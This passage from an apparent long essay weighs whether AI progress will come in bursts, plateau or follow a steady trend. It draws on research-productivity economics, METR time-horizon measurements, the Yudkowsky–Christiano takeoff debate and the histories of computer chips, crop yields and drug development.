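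Even a perfect count of nouns would be a poor measure of what AI systems can do. One of the nanoGPT records required changing only a single constant, and neither that kind of change nor scaling up a model adds a new noun to an abstract. New ideas also often take existing words, as "attention", "agent" and "prompt" did, and the count misses these because the nouns aren't new. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted phrases, which partly answers the objection about reused words.

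Counting new ideas can make a breakthrough look minor, as Lu and colleagues' own example from biology shows. AlphaFold made reliable models available for almost any protein, yet it produced a smaller rise in new nouns than cryo-electron microscopy had. They suggest that AlphaFold mostly revived research questions that had become nearly dormant.

AI's own record also suggests that a shrinking vocabulary does not mean improvements are running out. The fall in vocabulary that Lu and colleagues call severe came after 2017, yet the training time needed to match GPT-2 has been cut 700-fold since 2019.

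Published papers have also become a less complete record of the most advanced work. In April 2025, current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had made it harder to publish research to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or dataset sizes of several of their largest systems. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14 percent since 2020.

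Many younger companies hardly publish at all. The metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues studied 317 AI startups valued at more than $1 billion and found that over half had never led a research paper. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had led five or more. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a news report in Chinese, 许 (2026) noted that the study left out the blog posts and technical reports in which such companies often announce their work.

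Academic publishing, by contrast, has become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) found that the number of papers at five leading AI conferences grew tenfold between 2014 and 2024, and the share providing both code and data rose from 11 to 64 percent. Secrecy at a few companies would barely change a count based on millions of papers. But it would hide improvements at the companies with the best models and keep new terms from spreading to everyone else.

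The paper can show that computer scientists have crowded into fewer topics, and it gives some reason to worry that breakthroughs will become rarer. It does not measure model performance, so it cannot show that models are improving more slowly. If the worry is right, the gaps between breakthroughs should grow. But by the paper's dates, about five years passed between AlexNet and the transformer, and another five between the transformer and the spread of LLMs. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend. Still, LLMs grew directly out of the transformer, so in that case concentrating on the winning approach helped produce the next breakthrough.

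### The burden of knowledge

Progress could also slow because people have to know much of what others have already discovered before they can improve a technology, and that body of knowledge keeps growing. They can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialize, which means each project needs more people. Economists call this the burden of knowledge.

If a career lasts 40 years, including training, and training grows from six years to ten, the time left for research falls by 12 percent, from 34 years to 30. If a project that once took one expert now takes two, the same number of researchers can run only half as many projects. Both changes would raise β in the law of idea production, as a shortage of easy ideas would.

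The remedies are different, however. When the burden of knowledge is heavy, there may still be many good improvements for people who know enough to see them, and better teaching or tools could help more researchers find them. A breakthrough may even reduce the burden by making old expertise unnecessary. For example, someone who entered language modelling in 2019 could skip much of what earlier researchers had to learn about recurrent networks. The burden should then grow again as papers on the new technique accumulate, which would add to a slowdown after a burst.

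For AI, the usual evidence is indirect. In a sample of 5,186 papers from twelve long-running AI journals and conferences, the average numbers of authors and references per paper rose between 1983 and 2023. Both rose faster in a sample of 1,422 prominent preprints that begins in 2012. Mathematics and economics papers show similar trends. A growing burden of knowledge would produce these trends, since specialists need collaborators and newer work builds on more earlier work.

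Changing habits could produce it too. Universities may expect students to write more papers than they used to, and joining other people's projects is one way to do that. A more direct test would be to measure how old researchers are when they first publish and how often they change fields, but the samples don't include either.

Bekkerman and colleagues give reasons to doubt reference counts in particular as a measure of how much authors need to know. The share of computer-science papers with a section on related work rose from 32 percent in 2015 to 66 percent in 2025. This convention lengthens reference lists whether or not authors need to know more. The average number of references in computer science has also begun to level off, which they attribute to papers adopting a common format. They suspect that AI tools for searching the literature had raised the average earlier. Teams have kept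 growing along their earlier trend, except in Asia, where computer-science teams have grown faster since 2022.

The large movement of researchers into AI is also some evidence against a heavy burden of knowledge. If newcomers needed a decade of study, few people would move in after 30 years in another field. But this evidence is weak for the research that matters most here, because improving the best models takes more knowledge than publishing a paper on an AI topic.

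Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, looked for the same kind of slowdown across all of science. They scored 45 million papers and 3.5 million patents on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that later researchers cite the work instead of its predecessors, and −1 means that they cite both. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. The average for patents in computers and communications fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010, and the average fell in every other field too.

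Park and colleagues doubt that a shortage of easy ideas explains why papers and patents have become less disruptive, because different fields would be unlikely to run out at similar times. They attribute the decline to researchers reading and citing a narrower range of work. Their evidence on the burden of knowledge is mixed, because in fields with more accumulated knowledge, papers tended to be more disruptive but patents less disruptive.

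"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" also found that the number of highly disruptive works per year stayed nearly constant while the total grew enormously. This looks more like steady progress that takes more and more effort than like a plateau. The data end in 2010, two years before AlexNet.

### What a plateau should look like

To be testable, the plateau view has to predict that gains per year will eventually fall well below the earlier trend even though effort is still rising. A fall in gains per unit of effort, like the one Bloom and colleagues found, is not enough, because the law of idea production also implies it.

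The two models do differ before that stage. The table shows each year's gain divided by that year's effort, using the examples from the first section, with effort doubling every year.

| Year | Effort | Finite stock: doublings per unit | Law of idea production: doublings per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

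Under the law, the yield per unit soon starts falling by about half each year, which the doubling of effort just offsets. With a finite stock, it falls by 28 percent in the second year, 48 percent in the third, 71 percent in the fourth and 90 percent in the fifth. An accelerating fall is therefore an early sign of a plateau, since it begins while yearly gains are still growing, and the gains don't drop until the fourth year. The second year alone would be misleading, because the stock that is about to run out has the better yield that year.

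Published papers cannot supply these numbers. Companies have the best records, and some have begun to release parts of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers both research inputs, such as the use of AI agents, and outputs, such as experiments and an index of capability.

People who claimed in 2024 that AI had hit a wall were predicting the second stage, in which the gains themselves fall. Anyone who makes this prediction should name the breakthrough whose gains are running out. Otherwise, they can dismiss any later progress as the result of a new breakthrough.

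## The case for a steady trend

People who expect a steady trend accept that every technique runs out of easy improvements, but they doubt that this reveals much about the field as a whole. A technology rests on many techniques at different stages, so some improve quickly while others level off. If new techniques keep arriving and research effort keeps growing, overall progress can stay smooth for decades. On this view, a breakthrough is an ordinary part of the trend and gives no reason to expect either a burst or a plateau.

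The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a bold version of the steady-trend view. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of such forecasts, traces it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, which climbs and then flattens. But he argued that each one builds on those before it, and the book quotes his name for the result, "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last. A steady trend requires only that each new technique contribute about as much as the previous one.

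### Overlapping stocks

The finite-stock model shows how a series of plateaus can add up to a trend. Take the earlier stock of ten doublings, with researchers finding 20 percent of the remainder each year, and suppose that a new stock of the same kind opens every three years. In the fourth year the first stock yields only 1.0 doubling, but the second opens and adds 2.0. The seventh year brings 3.5 doublings and the tenth 3.8. Progress eventually settles into a cycle of 4.1, 3.3 and 2.6 doublings a year. The peak comes from adding up the yields of all the stocks, old and new:

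2 + 2 × 0.8³ + 2 × 0.8⁶ + … = 2 / (1 − 0.8³) = 4.1

The average is 3.3 doublings a year, which is the size of a stock divided by the years between openings. It doesn't depend on the share of the remaining stock that researchers find each year. If that share were half instead of 20 percent, yearly progress would cycle through 5.7, 2.9 and 1.4 doublings, with the same average. In this model, extra work on stocks that are already open makes progress less even but no faster in the long run.

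The ripple disappears if new stocks open every year. Progress would climb to a constant 10 doublings a year if those stocks were the same size, and stay at 3.3 if they were a third as large. The table starts in a year when a stock opens, after the cycle has settled, and shows what happens if no more stocks open after that.

| Doublings found in | Every three years | Every three years, then none | Every year, a third the size | Every year, a third the size, then none |
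|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Year 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Year 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Year 4 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Year 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Year 6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

When breakthroughs stop opening new stocks of easy progress, progress shrinks by a fifth each year. If a new stock usually opens every three years, nobody could see the difference until the fourth year, and even then the next breakthrough might just be late. A long steady record is therefore weak evidence that breakthroughs are still arriving.

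Breakthroughs come at irregular times. If they came at random, once every three years on average, and each opened a stock of easy progress, yearly progress would average 3.3 doublings with a standard deviation of about 1.9. With ten times as many breakthroughs, each opening a stock a tenth the size, the standard deviation would fall to 0.6. A smooth record therefore suggests that progress came from many modest breakthroughs, and that losing any one of them would have made little difference.

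New stocks may get harder to find. If the interval between them stretched from three years to six, the average would fall to 1.7 doublings a year. Keeping the trend steady would then take enough extra researchers to stop the interval from stretching, much as Jones thought rising schooling and research had kept US growth steady.

### When one part levels off

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School showed that a flattening curve can be misleading. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), he followed the components of computer disk drives, including the heads that read and write data. Manufacturers first made the heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. IBM expected ferrite to reach its limits and spent years developing heads made from thin metal films, which it first sold in 1979.

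Christensen found that individual components followed S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different points in different companies. Some manufacturers got far more out of an old component than others did. He argued that a technique may stagnate because engineers expect it to and stop working on it. Companies that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones.

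Disk drives kept improving even though IBM's ferrite heads reached a plateau. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen put the average growth in data stored per square inch of disk at about 35 percent a year, which means a doubling every 2.3 years. Similarly, in Ayres's example of tire cords, nylon and polyester kept improving tires after rayon stalled. AI systems also have many parts to improve, as the nanoGPT speedrun showed.

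Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, also start from overlapping curves, but they expect a plateau. They treat an AI system's capability as the product of its base model and its reasoning, the ability to work through a problem step by step, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Their simplified model multiplies k S-curves together:

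f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α is the gap between one curve's midpoint and the next. Because the curves multiply, their growth rates add. Each curve grows at a constant proportional rate well before its midpoint and hardly at all well after it. With three techniques, the combined growth rate falls from about 3 units to 2, then 1, then 0, dropping at each midpoint because all three techniques grow from the start and no new one joins them. The overlapping stocks keep their pace only because new ones open.

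Ge and colleagues fitted a version of this model to time horizons measured by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. The S-curve for base models had its midpoint in November 2024, and the one for reasoning had its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. They offered this forecast as a plausible alternative to the exponential, not a firm prediction. When they fitted a single S-curve to the whole record, its midpoint fell in June 2025.

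The single S-curve, with its midpoint in June 2025, soon proved wrong. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, so time horizons could at most double from their June 2025 level. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which puts the ceiling at around five hours or less. In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR also explains there that it does not fit S-curves because the early part of one looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

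The forecast of a slowdown from mid-2026 looks doubtful too. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure. Ge and colleagues could still reply that a newer breakthrough than reasoning was driving this progress, since they expect a plateau only if breakthroughs stop.

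Whether a trend looks steady also depends on how progress is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises at a fairly constant rate with each doubling of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains. A system that improved at a constant pace would make the first gain quickly and then seem to slow down, which could look like a burst followed by a plateau.

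### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

The account of overlapping stocks assumes that a breakthrough adds its gains gradually. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether it could bring a sudden jump instead. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued in 2018 that someone usually builds a slightly worse version of an invention before the good one, and that the worse version is almost as useful. This is partly because, if a powerful system is worth building today, half the budget would probably have bought a weaker but still profitable one six months earlier. By the time the best version arrives, earlier ones have already produced most of the change.

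Christiano applied this to the whole economy. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander notes that a doubling currently takes about 25 years, so even a four-year doubling would be a dramatic acceleration. Alexander adds that the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth curve in British output.

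The argument also implies that the first version of a new technique will usually be worse than the best version of the old one. The new technique improves faster and eventually overtakes the old one, at which point the trend speeds up without a jump. That would fit what happened in 2025. As Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), developers greatly scaled up the training behind reasoning models, and progress on METR's tasks became perhaps 50 percent faster without any very large jump.

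Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, objected that a slightly worse version can be nearly useless when success depends on a threshold. If each neutron in a nuclear chain reaction leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations. If it leads to 1.001, the number of neutrons has grown about 22,000-fold. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. Yudkowsky suspected that AI able to improve itself would have a similar threshold, and that the last version below it might come only days before the first above it.

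Yudkowsky's best example against a steady trend is the human brain. Chimpanzee brains have most of the same machinery, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness and should achieve it gradually. Yudkowsky replied that a modest change to a brain still produced abilities across many fields at once, so designs with that property must exist, whatever process finds them.

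History gives some support to both steady progress and sudden jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, searched 38 technological trends for sudden jumps and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once, judged by the earlier trend. Several of these jumps happened because a technology had to cross a threshold before it could compete at all. The Wright Flyer flew at 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but no aircraft could set a record for a nonstop Atlantic crossing until it had a range of some 1,600 miles. The first to make the crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The transatlantic record jumped even though aircraft had improved step by step.

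Jumps were much rarer in the measures that people cared about most. Grace counted an average of 4.6 jumps of any size per trend in 16 trends for single product features, such as ship size, compared with 0.7 per trend in the other 22. The two AI trends were smooth. Computer chess improved so evenly that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier entries in its image-recognition contest. This supports Christiano's view wherever developers work hard on overall performance. An ability that nobody is measuring or trying to improve could still appear suddenly.

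Changes of pace are a bigger problem for the steady-trend view. Grace found sharp ones in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. The brightest light that people could produce had been gaining about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then gained an average of 90 percent a year over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. A forecast of steady progress would have failed badly in both cases. But Grace calls the link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that needs checking. The true share of trends with a sharp change is also probably lower, since the team picked many of these trends because someone suspected a jump.

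### Where the three views part

The views disagree mainly on four questions.

- How long do the gains from a breakthrough last? If researchers find a fifth of the remaining gains each year, the next breakthrough has time to take over. If they find nine-tenths in the first year, progress comes in bursts with long gaps.
- How does research effort respond? A rush to the new technique makes a burst larger and can also bring on a plateau. A steady trend needs effort to keep growing, with enough of it going into the search for the next breakthrough.
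- How often do new breakthroughs come? The plateau view expects the interval between them to lengthen, and the steady-trend view expects growing effort to hold it roughly constant.
- Does better AI itself add to research effort? In the examples so far, effort depends only on how many people work on a problem. If AI systems do part of the work, each improvement also speeds up the search for the next one. A burst might then not fade, and a long steady trend could start to accelerate without any new breakthrough.

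## Semiconductors, crops and drugs after their breakthroughs

AI's record is too short to show how long the gains from a breakthrough last, or what happens to research effort in the decades after one. Bloom and colleagues collected longer records of progress and research effort for three older industries: computer chips, farm crops and medicine. Most of these records go back to around 1970. Each industry had a well-known founding breakthrough, so its history shows whether a burst, a plateau or a steady trend followed.

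### How to measure research productivity

If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2 percent a year, and a generation later it takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level.

Because research uses machines, materials and test fields as well as people, Bloom and colleagues measure it by dividing total research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. They call the result the effective number of researchers, meaning the number of graduates the money could hire. Matt Clancy (2023), an economist who studies innovation, gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*. An industry spends $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years.

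Dividing research spending by wages matters because wages rise as a country gets richer. Without that step, research would seem to become less productive even if the same number of people kept making the same progress. The method also partly adjusts for talent, because an industry that expands by hiring less able people pays them less, so they add less to the total research effort.

Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, meaning that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a fixed rate forever. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity instead fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, because research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth fell by a little under half.

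Some economists defended the assumption by pointing out that a larger economy makes more products. If the number of researchers per product stays the same, each product could still be improving at a constant rate, and national figures would not show it. Bloom and colleagues studied narrow industries partly to check this. They also set λ to 1, which assumes that researchers do not duplicate each other's work, and argued that halving the growth of effort, an extreme allowance for duplication, would not change the overall picture.

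### Computer chips

The transistor was invented at Bell Laboratories, whose owner, AT&T, licensed the patents widely. About a decade later, in 1958 and 1959, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor separately found ways to make a whole circuit from one piece of semiconductor. This was the breakthrough behind computer chips, and chipmakers could then improve their products by fitting more transistors onto each chip.

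In 1965 Gordon Moore, Fairchild's head of research, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. Ten years later he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, the pace now known as Moore's law. The early pace was about twice as fast as the later one, which looks like a burst, although chips had no earlier trend to compare it with and progress stayed fast and steady for decades afterwards.

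Keeping up that pace took far more research. Bloom and colleagues measured research spending at 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, using patent records to estimate the semiconductor share of research at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. By 2014 the effective number of researchers was 18 times its 1971 level, while density was still doubling about every two years. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. Other reasonable ways of counting the spending give a fall by a factor of 8 to 26.

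These figures are enough to estimate β, the measure of diminishing returns. Under the law of idea production with λ set to 1, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of A. A doubling every two years is growth of about 35 percent a year with continuous compounding, so

β × 35% = 6.8%

β = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2

A β of 0.2 is low. It means that each doubling of density takes about 14 percent more research than the one before. Density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and compounding the increase over those doublings accounts for the 18-fold rise in effort.

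The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, or about 5, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of density. Allowing for duplicated research doesn't change this: if λ were 0.75, the same records would give a β of 0.15, and r would still be 5. Depending on how spending is counted, r is between about 4.6 and 7.3.

Chip research thus had both sharply falling productivity and very high returns. This puzzled Bloom and colleagues at first, because research productivity fell faster in chips than in the US economy as a whole, where β is above 3. It fell faster because companies expanded chip research much more quickly than other research. Density therefore doubled 21 times, and even a small β reduces productivity a lot over that many doublings. Bloom and colleagues think companies accepted the falling productivity because computing is useful in almost every industry,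 so demand for better chips grew quickly enough to pay for the extra research.

A recalculation on Nintil, a blog about science and technology, tested whether the result depends on the choice of companies. It left out chip designers and counted only TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and the makers of chip-making equipment. The effective number of researchers at these companies rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015. If density doubled ten times in those twenty years, r was about 3.3. Returns may therefore have been lower in the later decades than over the whole period, although the two estimates cover different companies.

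The same analysis suggests that Intel accounted for some of the fall in productivity. Intel spent far more on research than any rival, and its spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, compared with 2.4-fold at its competitor AMD. Between 2016 and 2020, AMD's best processors became about six times as fast on a common test, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast. AMD started from behind and could learn from Intel's work, so the comparison makes its research look more productive than it was. But an industry's research productivity can also fall because its largest spender is doing badly.

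By 2020 transistor counts were still rising exponentially, but growth in other measures, such as the speed of a single processor core, had slowed. Clancy reports that few people expect density to keep doubling at the old pace. If density growth slows while research spending continues to grow, estimates of β that include the recent years will be higher than 0.2.

### Crops

Hybrid corn is a well-known breakthrough in American farming. Breeders cross two inbred lines, and the offspring grow more vigorously than either parent. Plants grown from saved seed lose much of this vigour, so farmers buy new seed each year, which gives seed companies a reason to pay for research. Commercial hybrids spread through the Corn Belt in the 1930s.

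US corn yields stayed at around 26 bushels an acre from the 1860s to the mid-1930s, then passed 50 bushels by 1960 and 160 by 2015. After hardly improving for seventy years, they have been rising for more than eighty, which looks like sustained progress rather than a burst that faded.

In the Green Revolution, Norman Borlaug and other breeders developed short-stemmed wheat in the 1950s and 1960s that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over when farmers used plenty of fertilizer. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. This burst came from extra land, water and fertilizer as well as the new seed.

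Bloom and colleagues cover the United States from 1969 to 2009, so their figures show the long period after both breakthroughs but not the initial burst of progress. They measured progress by the harvest per acre planted, smoothed to remove the effects of weather, and counted both public and private research spending. Their narrow measure of research effort covers only work on better seeds, while the broad one adds research on protecting crops, such as herbicides and pesticides. The yearly yield growth in the table is the average implied by their estimates.

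| Crop | Yield growth per year | Rise in effort, seeds only | β, seeds only | Rise in effort, with crop protection | β, with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 1.4% | 23.0-fold | 7.2 | 5.3-fold | 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 1.2% | 23.4-fold | 6.3 | 7.3-fold | 3.8 |
| Cotton | 1.4% | 10.6-fold | 2.5 | 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
| Wheat | 0.9% | 6.1-fold | 6.8 | 2.0-fold | 3.7 |

Yields of these four crops rose fairly steadily between 1960 and 2015, roughly doubling. But relative to the progress made, sustaining this growth took much more research than sustaining progress in chips. Even on the broad measure, corn has a β of 4.5, which means that the next doubling of its yields would take about 23 times as much research as the last one. Its returns to research effort, r, are about 0.2, compared with 5 for chips.

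Yield growth also differed among the four crops. Research productivity in corn seeds fell 52-fold while research effort rose 23-fold, so growth in corn yields fell by more than half over the forty years. Growth in wheat yields fell by nearly half. Soybean yields grew slightly faster at the end of the period than at the start, and cotton yields grew almost three times as fast.

Cotton is the one case where research productivity rose, at least when research effort includes work on crop protection. American farmers began planting cotton with a gene for insect resistance in 1996. That breakthrough may have made new improvements possible, but the estimates do not isolate its effect.

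Average yields also depend on the land, so they would understate what breeders achieved if farmers had moved onto poorer soil. Bloom and colleagues answered that the planted area of some crops had shrunk, and that land quality would have had to fall at an implausible and accelerating rate to explain their results. They measured yield per acre rather than per farmer because tractors and other machines raise output per farmer even when seeds don't improve.

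Results are milder for a broader measure of progress, total factor productivity, which is the output that producers get from a given amount of labour, land, machinery and other inputs. In the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), Bloom and colleagues repeated their estimates with other ways of converting spending into researchers. β for total factor productivity in US agriculture as a whole was between 1.5 and 2.8, while β stayed between 3.7 and 6.4 for corn and at 0.2 for chip density.

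### Drugs and years of life

Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but it was in 1940 that Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford showed that it could save infected mice. Many companies then joined the search for antibiotics. They introduced more than 20 new classes between 1940 and the early 1960s, but only a handful in the decades that followed.

Antibiotics are the clearest example in the three industries of a burst followed by a plateau. Researchers found most of the early classes by screening soil microbes. Later screens kept turning up known compounds, as one would expect if the stock of improvements were finite. Falling returns also led many companies to leave the field, so effort did not keep rising as it did in chips.

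For drugs as a whole, the number of new products held up much better than the return on research spending. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, calculated how many new drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending. As Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* reports, that number had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over sixty years, that is about a hundredfold fall. Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards.

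The tools of drug research improved over the same decades. In a later OECD essay, Scannell compares some of these tools' efficiency gains with Moore's law, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than Moore's law. Cheaper experiments did not make drugs cheaper, which suggests that the experiments were not the main bottleneck.

In their 2012 paper, Scannell and colleagues offered several explanations for the decline. One is that a new drug has to improve on existing drugs, which become cheap once their patents expire. They compared this to a music business in which every old Beatles record is available almost free and new songs sell only if they are better. Another is that regulators ask for more evidence after each safety scandal and seldom relax the rules. Either effect would make it harder to develop a successful new drug, even if researchers were not running out of useful molecules.

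Bloom and colleagues found a smaller decline, partly because they started in 1970 and counted researchers instead of dollars. They measured output by the number of new drugs approved each year, which had shown little trend for decades. Research effort rose ninefold. By 2007 research productivity had fallen to one-eleventh of its 1970 level, but by 2014 it had recovered to one-fifth.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved close to 50 new drugs a year between 2017 and 2025, about twice the average in the 2000s. Research spending rose too, so output per dollar recovered much less than the number of drugs did. About half of the recent approvals are for rare diseases, which makes the count a poor guide to how much these drugs improve health overall. Still, the repeated halving of output per dollar has stopped, which nobody would have forecast by extending the first sixty years of Eroom's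 law.

Bloom and colleagues therefore also measured progress in years of life. Their formula multiplies the share of deaths that a disease causes, the years of life lost per death, and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. Suppose cancer causes a quarter of all deaths, each person who dies of it loses 12 years of life, and cancer mortality falls by 2 percent in a year. The gain is 0.25 × 12 × 0.02, or 0.06 years per person, which is 60 years for every 1,000 people.

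Spending figures for single diseases are hard to find, so the number of scientific publications, or of publications on clinical trials, serves as the measure of research effort. The table shows how much effort rose and how much research productivity fell.

| Disease | Years | Rise in publications | Fall in years of life saved per publication | Rise in clinical trials | Fall in years of life saved per trial |
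|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

The estimated decline depends heavily on how research is measured. For all cancers together, research productivity per publication was almost as high in 2006 as in 1975, but productivity per trial was about a fifth as high.

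The yield of cancer research rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell. In 1985 each published trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. Bloom and colleagues concluded that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder to find. This fits the early rise in yields that Ayres expected after a breakthrough.

Life expectancy has risen more steadily. Women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest figure at the time has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840, at about the same pace before and after penicillin. In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by a stable 1.8 years per decade after 1950. A burst of progress in one class of drugs can therefore have little visible effect on the trend in overall health,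 which also depends on sanitation, nutrition, vaccines and surgery.

### What counts as progress

All these results depend on what the researchers chose to measure. Clancy describes a disagreement with Henry Kressel, who accepts that doubling transistor density has become harder but doubts that density is the right measure of progress in chips. Much of the research now has other goals, such as reducing energy use. If a company spends half its budget on energy efficiency, that half looks wasted when progress is measured by transistor density.

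Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel made a broader objection in 2021, arguing that progress consists mainly of new kinds of technology rather than improvements to old ones. For example, people invented the car instead of breeding ever faster horses. On this view, research productivity can fall in every existing technology but stay constant overall, because researchers keep moving to newer ones.

Bloom and colleagues also use measures that would capture a switch to a new technology. Years of life saved would include gains from replacing chemotherapy with gene therapy, and company sales include new products as well as old ones. In their samples of US public companies, research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year on average, and it rose in only about one in eight of the companies that they could follow for three decades. Clancy notes that Boeing and Hünermund found similar declines among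 companies in China and Germany.

But company sales are a loose measure of ideas, since a company can grow by entering a larger market or shrink because a rival cuts its prices. Total factor productivity for the whole economy is also a loose measure. Clancy cites Dietrich Vollrath's analysis, which traced part of the slowdown in US productivity since 2000 to changes that had little to do with technology, such as consumers spending more on services.

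The strongest defence of the results is their size. Research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years in most of these records, so for research productivity to have stayed constant, the technology's true growth rate would have had to double just as often. A technology that improved by 2 percent a year in 1970 would have had to improve by 4 percent in 1985, 8 percent in 2000 and 16 percent in 2015. Missing the same one or two percentage points of growth every year is too small an error to explain that difference. This argument supports the direction of the trend better than the exact values of β, which can change a lot with the choice of output.

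Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that productivity in inventing new products could have stayed constant, if the number of people doing that work also stayed constant and all the growth in research went into improving existing products. They consider this unlikely because it is hard to see why the search for new products would not have expanded too. They also mention that established companies may have moved toward defensive research, which protects their market position without advancing the technology. In that case, productivity would fall because researchers' goals had changed.

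### Percentages or absolute gains

Measuring progress by proportional growth has drawn the most criticism. Clancy illustrates the objection with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from about 100 bushels to 150. The annual growth rate therefore fell from 1.5 percent to 1.0 percent. Bloom and colleagues would call this a fall in research productivity, even though roughly the same research effort added about the same number of bushels each year.

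A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why proportional growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and write that it might have been more accurate to ask in their paper's title whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They use percentages because economists usually want to explain why incomes grow at a roughly constant percentage rate.

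The law of idea production shows exactly where the two yardsticks part. Multiplying both sides by A turns proportional growth into absolute growth:

yearly gain in A = θ · A^(1−β) · E^λ

When β is 1, A drops out of the right-hand side, so constant effort gives a constant absolute gain. Clancy's corn figures fit that case. When β is above 1, research becomes less productive in both absolute and percentage terms. When β is below 1, research becomes less productive in percentage terms but more productive in absolute terms.

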